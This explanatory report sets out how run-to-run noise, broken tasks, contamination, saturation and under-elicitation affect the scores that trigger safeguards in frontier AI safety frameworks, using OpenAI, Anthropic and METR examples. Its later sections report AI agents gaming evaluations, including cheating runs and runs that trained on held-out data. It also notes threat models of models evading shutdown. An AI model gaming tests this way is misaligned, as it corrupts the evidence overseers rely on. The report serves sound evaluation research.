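# How noisy, new and faulty AI capability tests are handled in safety threshold decisions

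## How a test score comes to trigger a safety commitment

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer lists the dangerous abilities it watches for in its most advanced models and promises stronger protections for any model that gains one. Much of the evidence about whether a model has such an ability comes from tests. A test score can change from one attempt to the next, rest on a handful of new problems, be wrong because the test has bugs, or understate the ability of a model that had poor tools. Even when a score is doubtful, the developer must decide whether to add the protections it promised.

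Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months (Anthropic, 2026). More companies followed after a 2024 government summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the evaluation group METR, lists Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI among others. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California now requires large developers to publish one and can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

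The domains overlap across companies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyber attack, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds radiological and nuclear weapons and large-scale manipulation of people. It groups machine-learning research with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) include ones for chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and misaligned systems with access to sensitive assets. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no threshold for them.

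A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer promises to apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets two in each domain, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI must then tighten security and have safeguards against misuse in place before release. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could engineer one from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI's commitments then cover development as well as release, and it promises to halt development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. Because these thresholds are defined in words, someone has to translate them into tests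 that a computer can score.

### From one run to a safeguard

A hypothetical developer promises to restrict access to any model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. That ability is the capability threshold. The developer cannot test the model on real companies, so its engineers build 20 small simulated networks, with a secret file in each. Each network is a task, and one attempt by the model at a task is a run. A grading program checks whether the model retrieved the file. The 20 tasks scored together form a suite.

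The model attempts each task five times, for a total of 100 runs. It gets into eight of the networks on every run, never gets into another eight, and gets into each of the remaining four on two of the five runs. That makes 48 successes, so the suite score is 48%.

Before testing began, the developer set a trigger score of 50%. If the model crossed that score, the developer would take it as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. The model scored 48%, so no restriction followed.

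A different scoring rule would have changed that. The 48% is an estimate of pass@1, the chance that one attempt succeeds. An attacker who can keep trying cares more about pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts does. The model got into 12 of the 20 networks at least once in five tries, so if the developer scores pass@5, the same hundred runs give 60% and the trigger goes off. (Evaluators of software work often report a time horizon instead of a percentage: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated rate, usually 50%.)

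Real frameworks contain the same steps under other names. OpenAI calls the trigger scores on its automated tests "indicative thresholds". Google has "alert thresholds", which may draw on expert opinion as well as scores. Google intends them to flag a model that could reach the critical level before the next full assessment, so it sets them below that level to leave a safety buffer. Stelling and colleagues recommend such margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly.

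OpenAI and Google both still use judgment after a test result crosses a trigger. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its leaders, can call for deeper study first. Google can conclude that the model is still far from the critical level and adjust the alert threshold. Anthropic relies less on numbers fixed beforehand, and acknowledges in its 2026 policy that it cannot yet give much advance detail on which evaluations will be decisive. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

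### Why ruling out an ability is the harder job

Every score in this chain is a proxy for something developers worry about but cannot measure directly. The invented networks have no security staff watching for intruders, and their builders made sure there was a way in. A model could therefore do well on all 20 and still fail against a real bank.

The gap between what the test measures and what the threshold covers is wider in biology. OpenAI tests whether a model can supply critical information at five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work. The High threshold concerns what a novice could make with that information. Good answers are some evidence about this, but the novice would still have to do the physical work.

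By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the test results weren't enough to argue strongly that it was high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long trial in a physical laboratory to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

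Some tests come much closer to the dangerous act, and in these tests success is much stronger evidence of ability than failure is of inability. A model that breaks into a real, well-defended system once has shown that it can, whereas a hundred failed runs show only that it didn't succeed with the prompts, tools and time it was given. Testers therefore have to eliminate other explanations for failure before they can rule out an ability, which means concluding from the evidence that the model has not reached the capability threshold.

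In 2025, Anthropic set out what it would need to show that a model had not crossed a capability threshold. It had to make a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely routes to harm, provide strong evidence that the model lacked the relevant skills, and check that the results did not come from "issues with the test design". It also had to show that researchers with the resources a real attacker might have could not get useful results from the model, and forecast whether better training or prompting would change that before the next round of tests. If it could not do all this, it promised to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. This is called precautionary activation, in which a developer applies the safeguards of a higher level because it cannot rule out a crossing, without concluding that one happened.

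In August 2026, after a few days of internal tests on a model called Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in cyber attack. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. On September 1 it found that Astra did have Critical ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by then, in expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into an attack that ran commands on the host machine. It had also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. On September 3 OpenAI released the model with strengthened protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Nobody can run an equivalent demonstration with a pathogen, but even for cyber attack the experts had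 to extrapolate a little, because the Critical threshold refers to "many" well-protected systems.

Developers can show with little effort that a model is below a capability threshold by testing it on something much easier. Anthropic did this in 2025 for its AI research threshold. A model that could not do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks surely could not replace a junior researcher, so failing those tasks was enough to rule out the threshold. Once a model passes the easier test, the developer can no longer rule out the threshold this way and still knows little about whether the model has reached it.

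### Four sources of unreliability

Even a good proxy can give an inaccurate score, and one reason is chance. Language models choose their output partly at random, so the same model may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Run-to-run variance is the spread in a model's results when a tester repeats the same task under the same conditions. In the example, where the model scored 48%, this variance comes entirely from the four networks that the model enters two times in five. If the model's observed success rates are its true rates, an exact repeat of all hundred runs would have about a one in four chance of scoring at least 50%. Chance can raise a score as easily as lower it, and more runs reduce its effect.

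A task can also be broken, meaning that a defect in its instructions, environment or grader keeps its result from reflecting ability. Suppose that in one of the eight networks the model never entered, the server holding the secret file had failed to start, so nobody could have solved the task. If the developer drops that task, the score becomes 48 out of 95, or 50.5%, and the trigger goes off. Now suppose that in one of the eight networks the model always entered, the secret file sat in a public folder. The model's five successes there are cheating runs, meaning runs that score well by exploiting a flaw in the test (or, in other cases, by using a forbidden method) instead of solving the task. Dropping only that network lowers the score to 45%, while dropping both networks returns it to 48%. Running the tests more times would not fix either problem, because the defects would still be there.

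The suite itself may be too small or too new to give a reliable score. Its twenty networks are a small sample of those the engineers might have built, and a different twenty could have given a higher or lower score. The spread in scores that comes from the choice of tasks is called task-sampling variance. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range from a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. For the invented suite, the standard calculation gives an interval of roughly 28% to 68%. A trigger at 50% sits near the middle of that range, so the score is weak evidence of which side of the trigger the model is on. If the suite is new, few people have had time to find its bugs or learn what a given score means in practice.

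An older test suite can become saturated, meaning that models score so high that it no longer separates them or sets an upper bound on their ability. It can also become contaminated, meaning that its problems or solutions are in a model's training data, which inflates the model's score without any gain in skill. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The score saturated the suite, and OpenAI also suspected contamination, so it built a replacement from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. This addressed the contamination, but the replacement was both new and small. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test, which is stronger evidence of its ability than its percentage score.

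Finally, the tester may not have drawn out the model's full ability. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out and what better prompts, tools, training or more computing time would draw out. Suppose the invented developer allowed one hour per network, and four hours would have let the model break into two more networks on every run. The true figure for an attacker who spends four hours per network is then 58%. Chance, faulty tasks and thin suites can each make a model look stronger or weaker than it is, but under-elicitation can only make it look weaker. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time attempt at elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and Google warns that other people may put far more effort into drawing out an ability than its own testers did.

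### Whether doubtful results should count

The hypothetical developer has a test score of 48%, a trigger at 50%, and several reasons to doubt that the gap between them is reliable. It can give the result full weight, give it less weight, or exclude it.

Counting a flawed test's score in full holds the developer to a rule it fixed before it knew the result. This matters because nearly every test suite has flaws, and a company with a product to release will look hardest for the ones behind an unwelcome score. But a run on a failed server carries no information about the model, so it gives no reason to turn a safeguard on or leave it off. Giving doubtful results less weight is a compromise that uses the evidence a noisy score still contains. Unless someone decides in advance how much less, though, this brings back the discretion that a trigger score was supposed to limit. OpenAI explicitly allows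 such discretion, basing its determinations on a judgement of all the evidence, including how sound the test methods were.

A developer can raise a false alarm by treating a model as past a threshold it has not reached, or miss a crossing by treating a model as below a threshold it has passed. Both mistakes have downsides, and the developer still risks making one of them if it leaves a test result out, because it must still decide what to do with the model. That decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under OpenAI's procedure, the Safety Advisory Group may find no crossing and recommend no further action if the automated tests stay below their indicative thresholds, so discarding a high score tends to leave the lighter safeguards in place. Under the rule Anthropic had in 2025, the company had to demonstrate that the model fell short of the threshold, so discarding a low score removed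 part of that demonstration and could lead to stricter safeguards.

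## Why the same model scores differently each time

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. On a multiple-choice test, an unlucky pick affects only one question. But many of the tests behind trigger scores are agent tests, in which the model sends a long series of commands to a computer and reads the output, so an early pick affects everything after it.

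*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of one model on a task that asked for a small addition to Django, a framework for building websites. The two outputs were identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, the model started to write about searching for a piece of code in one run and about checking the source code in the other. In the first run, it then searched a single file, put its addition in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task. Both runs were at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token, so the outputs should in theory match. In practice, rounding errors and the way a server groups requests together can change which token gets the highest probability.

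The team paired three models with two scaffolds (a scaffold is the software that carries a model's commands to the computer). They ran each pair ten times at each of two temperatures on SWE-bench Verified, a suite of 500 real software problems. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier, and it changed what the test was measuring. On one scaffold, a model solved 31% of the tasks at its usual temperature but only 20% at zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, had already advised against lowering the temperature to get rid of noise, partly for this reason. All three models were open ones well below today's best. Scores have less room to vary when a model solves nearly every task than when it is near a trigger in the middle of the scale.

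Results on a single task can vary much more than the score for a whole suite. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. These swings partly cancel when a tester adds up many tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one coding test five times and reported an average score of 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.9, yet the model's result changed between pass and fail on 16 of the 32 test scenarios. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 18,000 runs on four scientific tasks while varying the model's size, its time limit and the information it received. About 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration.

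### Graders and servers

Some of the noise comes from how answers are graded. A program can check whether the model retrieved a secret file, but it cannot judge a research paper or a laboratory plan, so testers often use a second language model as the grader. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of a grader's verdicts on a question differed from its majority verdict on that question. Most questions were fairly stable, but each grader went against its own majority more than 20% of the time on eight of them. The test was deliberately hard, with closely matched answers, and both graders are now old.

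Testers who use much stronger graders still repeat the grading. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had agents write follow-ups to scientific papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra graded each follow-up four times against a detailed rubric, and the results were averaged for every item. Averaging reduces noise from the grader, but it doesn't measure whether the agent would write an equally good paper on its next attempt. Variation between the agent's attempts was the bigger problem in the *AgentLens* repeats, where about 60% of the variance came from whether the agent reached a working final state, which a program verified.

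Scores also depend on the computers that host a test. Anthropic discovered this when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a suite of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, did not match the public leaderboard. Server errors were causing up to 6% of the tasks to fail. Each task ran in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own share of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system shut down any container that exceeded its recommended share, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's provider was more lenient.

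Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares runs of the same model, scaffold and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap. Server errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% when containers could use three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no cap. The success rate hardly changed up to the threefold allowance, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Between the threefold allowance and no cap, however, it rose by almost 4 percentage points while errors fell by only 1.6. With more memory, the model could use methods that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, some models began by installing many standard software packages and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution, while others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed far less memory.

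Scores rose by 6 points from the strictest setting to the loosest. In a similar experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems, each run ten times, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.5 points, since those tasks need less of it. Anthropic concluded that a leaderboard lead of under 3 points deserves scepticism unless the testers have documented and matched their settings. Its engineers also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because servers answer more slowly when busy, but they did not measure this.

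Random server faults average out over many runs, but a tight memory limit lowers the score every time, so a developer could repeat the test a hundred times and still underestimate the model by about the same amount. This is a serious flaw in a test meant to rule out a dangerous ability, because an attacker can rent a machine with more memory. Time limits have the same effect. Terminal-Bench has since recalibrated its resources using Anthropic's method and now allows eight hours per task, which the best models rarely or never use up.

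Testers also have to decide how to score a run that crashed. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) counted every timeout and unrecoverable error as a wrong answer, reasoning that users would experience it as one. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. The score on the full suite would be 4.6 points higher if a model had solved all of the other 23 problems than if it had failed them all.

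### More runs or more tasks

Most of the statistics for handling this noise are old, and Miller's paper brought them together for language models. He treats the tasks in a suite as a random sample from a much larger population of tasks that someone could have written. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score the model would get on that whole population. For a suite of n pass-or-fail tasks, each run once, with a share p solved, it is

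SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. A score of 48% on 20 tasks has a standard error of about 11 points.

When the tester runs each task K times, the error has two parts. They add up as variances (a variance is the square of a standard error):

variance of the suite score = V(tasks) / n + V(runs) / (nK)

V(tasks) measures how much the model's true success rate varies between tasks, and V(runs) is the average variance between repeated runs of the same task. Adding tasks shrinks both parts of the score's variance, while adding runs per task shrinks only the second. In Miller's example, the model's success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the suite. Two runs of every task, compared with one, cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two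 thirds.

In the earlier example with 20 simulated networks, the model always got into eight, never got into another eight, and got into each of the other four on two runs out of five. V(tasks) is therefore about 0.20 and V(runs) about 0.05. With five runs per network, task sampling contributes a standard error of 10 points and run-to-run variance only about 2. Raising the number of runs per network from five to a hundred would reduce the combined standard error from 10.3 points to 10.1.

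In 2024, the US and UK governments' AI Safety Institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The US institute ran the model ten times on each of 40 hacking challenges from the public Cybench suite. It succeeded in 26.5% of runs, with a standard error of 6.6 points. Judging by the published success rates for each task, run-to-run variance accounted for less than one of those 6.6 points. The model solved several challenges every time and never solved 27 others, so nearly all the uncertainty came from the choice of challenges.

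A developer with a fixed number of runs should therefore spread them over as many tasks as it can. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, with 400 runs and V(tasks) five times V(runs), running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% smaller than running 10 tasks forty times each. In practice, this is hard because good dangerous-capability tasks are slow and expensive to write, whereas another run needs only computing time.

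This problem is easy to hide by accident. If the developer treats its hundred runs on 20 networks as a hundred independent results, the first formula gives a standard error of 5 points, half the correct figure. Miller warns against pooling runs this way, but Mustahsan and colleagues recommend the pooled formula for confidence intervals, even though they also give the correct split.

Related tasks cause a similar error. Suppose that the 20 networks were really five designs with four minor variants of each, and that a model able to break one variant could always break the other three. The developer would then have five independent results, and the standard error would be 22 points instead of 11. When tasks are related less closely than this, Miller's correction adds a term for every pair of tasks in the same group:

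SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all such pairs, in both orders

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on the two tasks and s̄ is the average score for the suite. The extra term is large when the model tends to pass or fail the tasks in a group together. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

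These formulas also rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) makes a sound case that a few dozen tasks are too few for this, and recommends methods designed for small samples. The problem is worst when scores are close to 0% or 100%. If a model fails all 20 tasks, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model could never succeed. An exact calculation for 20 independent tries gives a 95% interval for the success rate that reaches up to 17%.

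How much of this uncertainty a developer should count depends on what it wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Only estimates of the second include task-sampling variance, so their intervals are wider. A trigger score such as "50% on these 20 networks" refers to the fixed set, but the capability threshold it represents refers to networks in general. With enough runs, a developer can therefore be almost certain that a model is below the trigger and still have little idea whether it is below the threshold.

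Researchers who compare two models can avoid much of the task-sampling problem by running both on the same tasks, because a hard task tends to lower both scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that run-to-run noise usually makes up the larger part of the remaining noise. On a suite of 164 programming problems, two models need to be about 11 points apart before a simple comparison can separate them. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging repeated answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. Comparing models on the same tasks helps a developer learn whether a new model is better than the last one, but it doesn't help when the developer compares one model with a fixed trigger, because the trigger doesn't shift with the difficulty of the tasks as a second model's score would.

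### A model just below the trigger

A model with a true success rate of 45% on each of 20 tasks can still reach a 50% trigger by chance. With one run per task, it needs at least 10 successes. The chance of that is 41% under the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of successes in independent tries. With ten runs per task, it needs at least 100 successes out of 200, and the chance falls to about 9%. These figures assume that all runs are independent, that no task is broken, and that a score of exactly 50% counts as reaching the trigger.

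The same noise can hide a model that is above the trigger. The table adds a model whose true rate is 55%.

| True success rate on every task | Wrong result | One run per task | Ten runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Score reaches the trigger | 41% | 9% |
| 55% | Score falls short of the trigger | 25% | 7% |

The first row is higher because of ties. The weaker model gets exactly ten successes out of 20 about 16% of the time. If the developer had written "more than 50%" instead of "at least 50%", the model's chance of setting off the trigger on one run per task would fall from 41% to 25%. Because this wording matters on a small suite, a developer should choose it before seeing any results.

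The benefit from ten runs depends heavily on the assumption that every task is equally hard. Now imagine a model that always solves 45% of the tasks the engineers might have written and never solves the others. If they pick 20 at random, the model still has a 41% chance of reaching the trigger, because they may happen to pick ten or more that it can solve. Repeating the runs makes no difference at all: the model gets the same score every time. Real suites fall between these extremes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on Cybench were close to the second one. (The same two kinds of variance affect time horizons.)

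### Average, any success, or best run

So far the score has been pass@1. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. Testers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k. Some also report pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is p^k for a model with success rate p. For a model with a 45% success rate on every task, pass@1 is 45%, pass@5 is 95% and pass^5 is 2%. A 50% trigger is therefore ambiguous unless the developer specifies which measure it applies to.

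The differences in real tests can still change the verdict, though they are smaller because a model always solves some tasks and never solves others. One agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' study solved 34% of tasks on a single attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 53% at least once and 15.5% every time.

Testers have to calculate pass@k separately for each task and then average. If a tester makes m runs of a task and c of them succeed, the usual estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success:

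pass@k for one task = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One success in ten runs gives a pass@5 of exactly 50%. Putting the suite average into the simpler formula can go badly wrong. For the developer's 20 networks, an average of 48% would imply a pass@5 of 96%. The real figure was 60%, because no number of retries got the model into the eight networks that it never entered.

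The right statistic depends on how much a failed attempt matters to the person using the model. US AISI and UK AISI used pass@10 for tasks where a user could easily check the model's answer and try again if it failed. For example, a criminal looking for flaws in a downloaded program can run the model hundreds of times in private and needs only one working attack. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, from the security company Irregular, follows similar logic. It sorts tasks by difficulty and rates a model at the level where its success rate falls below a low threshold, such as 10%. At a 10% success rate, an attacker with ten tries has a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once.

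Pass@1 is a better guide when a failed attempt gives the attacker away, or when the user can't tell a good answer from a bad one. An intruder on a company network may get only one chance before security staff lock him out, and ten sets of laboratory instructions are of little use to a novice who doesn't know which set is right. Reliability matters even more when every step of a long plan has to work. A model that gets each of five necessary steps right 90% of the time, with no chance to correct mistakes, completes the plan only 59% of the time.

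Some tasks have no pass mark. If the task is to make a program run faster, a user can run the model several times and keep the fastest version, so the best run is a reasonable measure of what the user ends up with. Anthropic has reported best runs for some of its AI research tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (*Identical Runs, Different Results*, 2026) measured the benefit of repeated runs on a task where coding agents tried to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. Keeping the best of three valid results reliably gave a better program than a single run. But three runs were far too few to rank the combinations, because the weaker of two combinations came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

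Using the best run is a problem because its score tends to rise as testers add runs, even though the model has not changed. If the model with a 45% success rate goes through the 20 tasks once, its expected score is 45%. The expected best score is 54% over three passes and 62% over ten, and there is a more than 99% chance that at least one of the ten passes reaches the 50% trigger. A developer that uses best runs has to fix the number of runs in advance, ideally at the number of tries a real user or attacker could make, and set the trigger to match.

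The highest-scoring run is also the most likely to contain an error. Ten of Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's 312 runs broke the task's rules on how the agent could use the data, for example by training on the file meant for checking results. Those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs.

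## Broken tasks and cheating runs: how each scoring rule changes the result

Extra runs cannot correct for a broken task. Suppose four of the 20 tasks in a suite are impossible because engineers built them incorrectly, so even a perfect model would score only 80%. With five runs per task, a model that succeeds in 60% of its runs on the working tasks would succeed in 48 of 80 runs on those tasks and in none of the 20 runs on the impossible ones. Its suite score would be 48%, just under a 50% trigger that it would have crossed on the working tasks alone.

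Other faults raise the score. A grader may check only part of the work, or the answer may be somewhere the model can find it. If the model passes four tasks on every run because of such faults, and solves 40% of the other 16, it scores 52% and sets off the trigger.

An evaluator who knew which tasks were faulty could drop them and get the right figure in both cases. Usually nobody knows, so someone has to search for the faulty tasks, and the score depends partly on where they search.

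### How a task becomes impossible

This can easily happen in SWE-bench Verified, the suite of 500 real software problems. Each problem comes from a fault that programmers have already fixed. The model gets a description of the fault and has to change the program, and hidden tests then check the result. Those tests come from the original fix, so they can reject a different fix that works just as well.

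OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests were too narrow because they required details of one particular solution. One problem asked for a diagram tool to read an extra kind of label in program code. Its tests loaded a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 26 problems, the tests were too wide because they checked for things the description didn't ask for. One of these was based on a fix for three faults in a mathematical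 function. The description mentioned only one of the faults, but the tests covered all three. The remaining seven problems had various other faults.

If all 82 problems were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. A developer who saw scores level off like this might mistake the test's ceiling for a limit on the models' ability.

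But the 82 problems did not lower every model's score equally. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its engineers considered almost impossible. While working on one of them, the model recalled the software's release notes, including the name of a setting that the tests required but the description omitted. Every frontier model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems, so all of them had been trained on part of the suite. A faulty problem lowers the score of a model that was not trained on the answer, but a model that was can still pass it. No fixed correction, such as adding 16 points to every score, would be right for both.

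OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the suite and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. It could have dropped the 82 problems and recalculated, but the auditors had checked only problems that a model often failed. Some of the other 362 may have tests that are too easy to pass, and the recalculated score would still have included them.

### Dropping tasks after seeing the results

Reviewing only a model's failures can bias its score badly. Suppose a model solves 10 of 20 tasks, for a score of 50%. The engineers read its 10 failures, decide that four of those tasks were faulty, and drop them. The score rises to 10 out of 16, or 62.5%.

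That figure is right if the four tasks were impossible and the other 16 are sound. Impossible tasks always end up among the failures, so the engineers could find them there. But a model can pass many faulty tasks by luck. Suppose eight of the 20 tasks had instructions with two reasonable readings, the grader accepted only one of them, and the model guessed right on four of the eight. It also solved six of the 12 clear tasks, so its score is 50% with or without the ambiguous ones. Engineers who read only the failures will find the four tasks where the model guessed wrong, drop them, keep the four where it guessed right, and report 62.5%.

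METR ran into this problem in November 2025, when it tested an OpenAI coding model called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's models might become dangerous over the following six months in either of two ways: by making AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or by acquiring their own computing resources and evading shutdown. Its main measure was the time horizon. METR has estimates of how long a skilled person needs for each of its 170 software tasks, and it fits a curve to the model's results, which can be written as

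chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

The time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR's staff then read many of the failed runs of an earlier version of the model to check that the suite still had unsolved tasks that weren't broken, since most suites eventually run out of them. They found seven problematic tasks, some with ambiguous instructions and others that relied on abilities or tools METR's setup did not provide. Without those seven, the time horizon was 3 hours 28 minutes.

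METR kept the lower figure as its main result. It called its check "a highly biased procedure" because it had investigated only failed runs. It also expected that finding more faults of this kind would raise the time horizon somewhat further.

Dropping the same seven tasks also raised the time horizon of GPT-5, the earlier model that METR used for comparison, by about 28%, from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 2 hours 55 minutes. The new model's time horizon rose by the same proportion, so its lead over GPT-5 was about 18% either way, and METR concluded that the broken tasks had not hidden a larger improvement. But if the seven tasks really were broken, both models' time horizons were about 28% longer than the main results suggested, and both models were closer to any fixed level of danger.

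A developer can avoid this bias by deciding which tasks to exclude before testing the model. OpenAI did this when it built SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an older suite, and the company kept 500. OpenAI then ran a fixed subset of 477, leaving out the same 23 problems for every model. Nobody could choose those 23 to improve a particular result, though the subset can still be easier or harder than the full 500.

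Checks made before testing also miss many faults. The 82 faulty problems in the later audit had all passed the 2024 review. Some faults become obvious only when a capable model writes a correct solution and the tests reject it, so evaluators have to check the problems again after testing. The bias is smaller if they read the successful runs as carefully as the failed ones.

### Scoring a run that cheated

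Evaluators do have one strong reason to read successful runs, which is to find cheating. Once they find a cheating run that the grader passed, they can count it as a failure, count it as a success, or discard it. If a model makes n runs, of which s are honest successes and c are cheating runs that passed, the three scores are

cheating fails: s / n

cheating is discarded: s / (n − c)

cheating passes: (s + c) / n

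Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks once each, solves nine honestly, cheats on four and fails seven. It scores 45% if the cheating runs count as failures, 56% if the evaluator discards them and 65% if they count as passes. If a score of 50% triggers safeguards, the evaluator's choice of scoring rule determines whether they apply.

The developer needs to know how many tasks the model would have solved if it had attempted all of them honestly. Counting the four cheating runs as failures gives the lowest possible answer, because it assumes the model could not have solved any of those tasks. Counting them as passes gives the highest, because it assumes the model could have solved all four. Discarding them assumes the model would have done as well on those four tasks as on the rest, which is too generous if it cheats mainly on tasks it cannot solve any other way.

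The evaluator could avoid all three assumptions by repairing the tasks and running them again, but often has little time before a release. METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks. Eight days in, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version under test and said that METR should ideally repeat its runs. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to check 385 runs for cheating. The monitor flagged 27 runs, and METR's staff judged that 14 of them were real cases. The monitor had caught 95% of cases in an earlier collection of known cheating by other models, so it probably missed very few of the familiar kinds. Its false alarms were a bigger problem, because automatically failing every flagged run would have penalised the model for 13 runs in which it had not cheated.

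METR counted the 14 confirmed runs as failures. Counting them as successes would have raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. The effect is large for 4% of the runs because the curve has a gentle slope. METR estimated that the model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 30 minutes, which implies a b of about 0.8. With that slope, a shift in the curve that raises the success rate from 50% to 57% on tasks near the time horizon lengthens the time horizon by about 40%.

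METR also tried both changes together. The table gives all four results.

| How METR scored cheating runs | All tasks | Without the seven problematic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 2h 42m | 3h 28m |
| As successes | 3h 50m | 5h 15m |

The confidence interval for the highest figure runs from 2 hours to more than 17.

METR then checked whether its suite could have measured a much longer time horizon. It constructed a hypothetical composite agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. The composite had a time horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven problematic tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was far below both, so METR concluded that the suite was not saturated. The composite figures are too high to describe any real agent, because METR picked the luckiest result on each task after seeing them all, and some of those results may have come from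 cheating.

### Why the verdict on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not change

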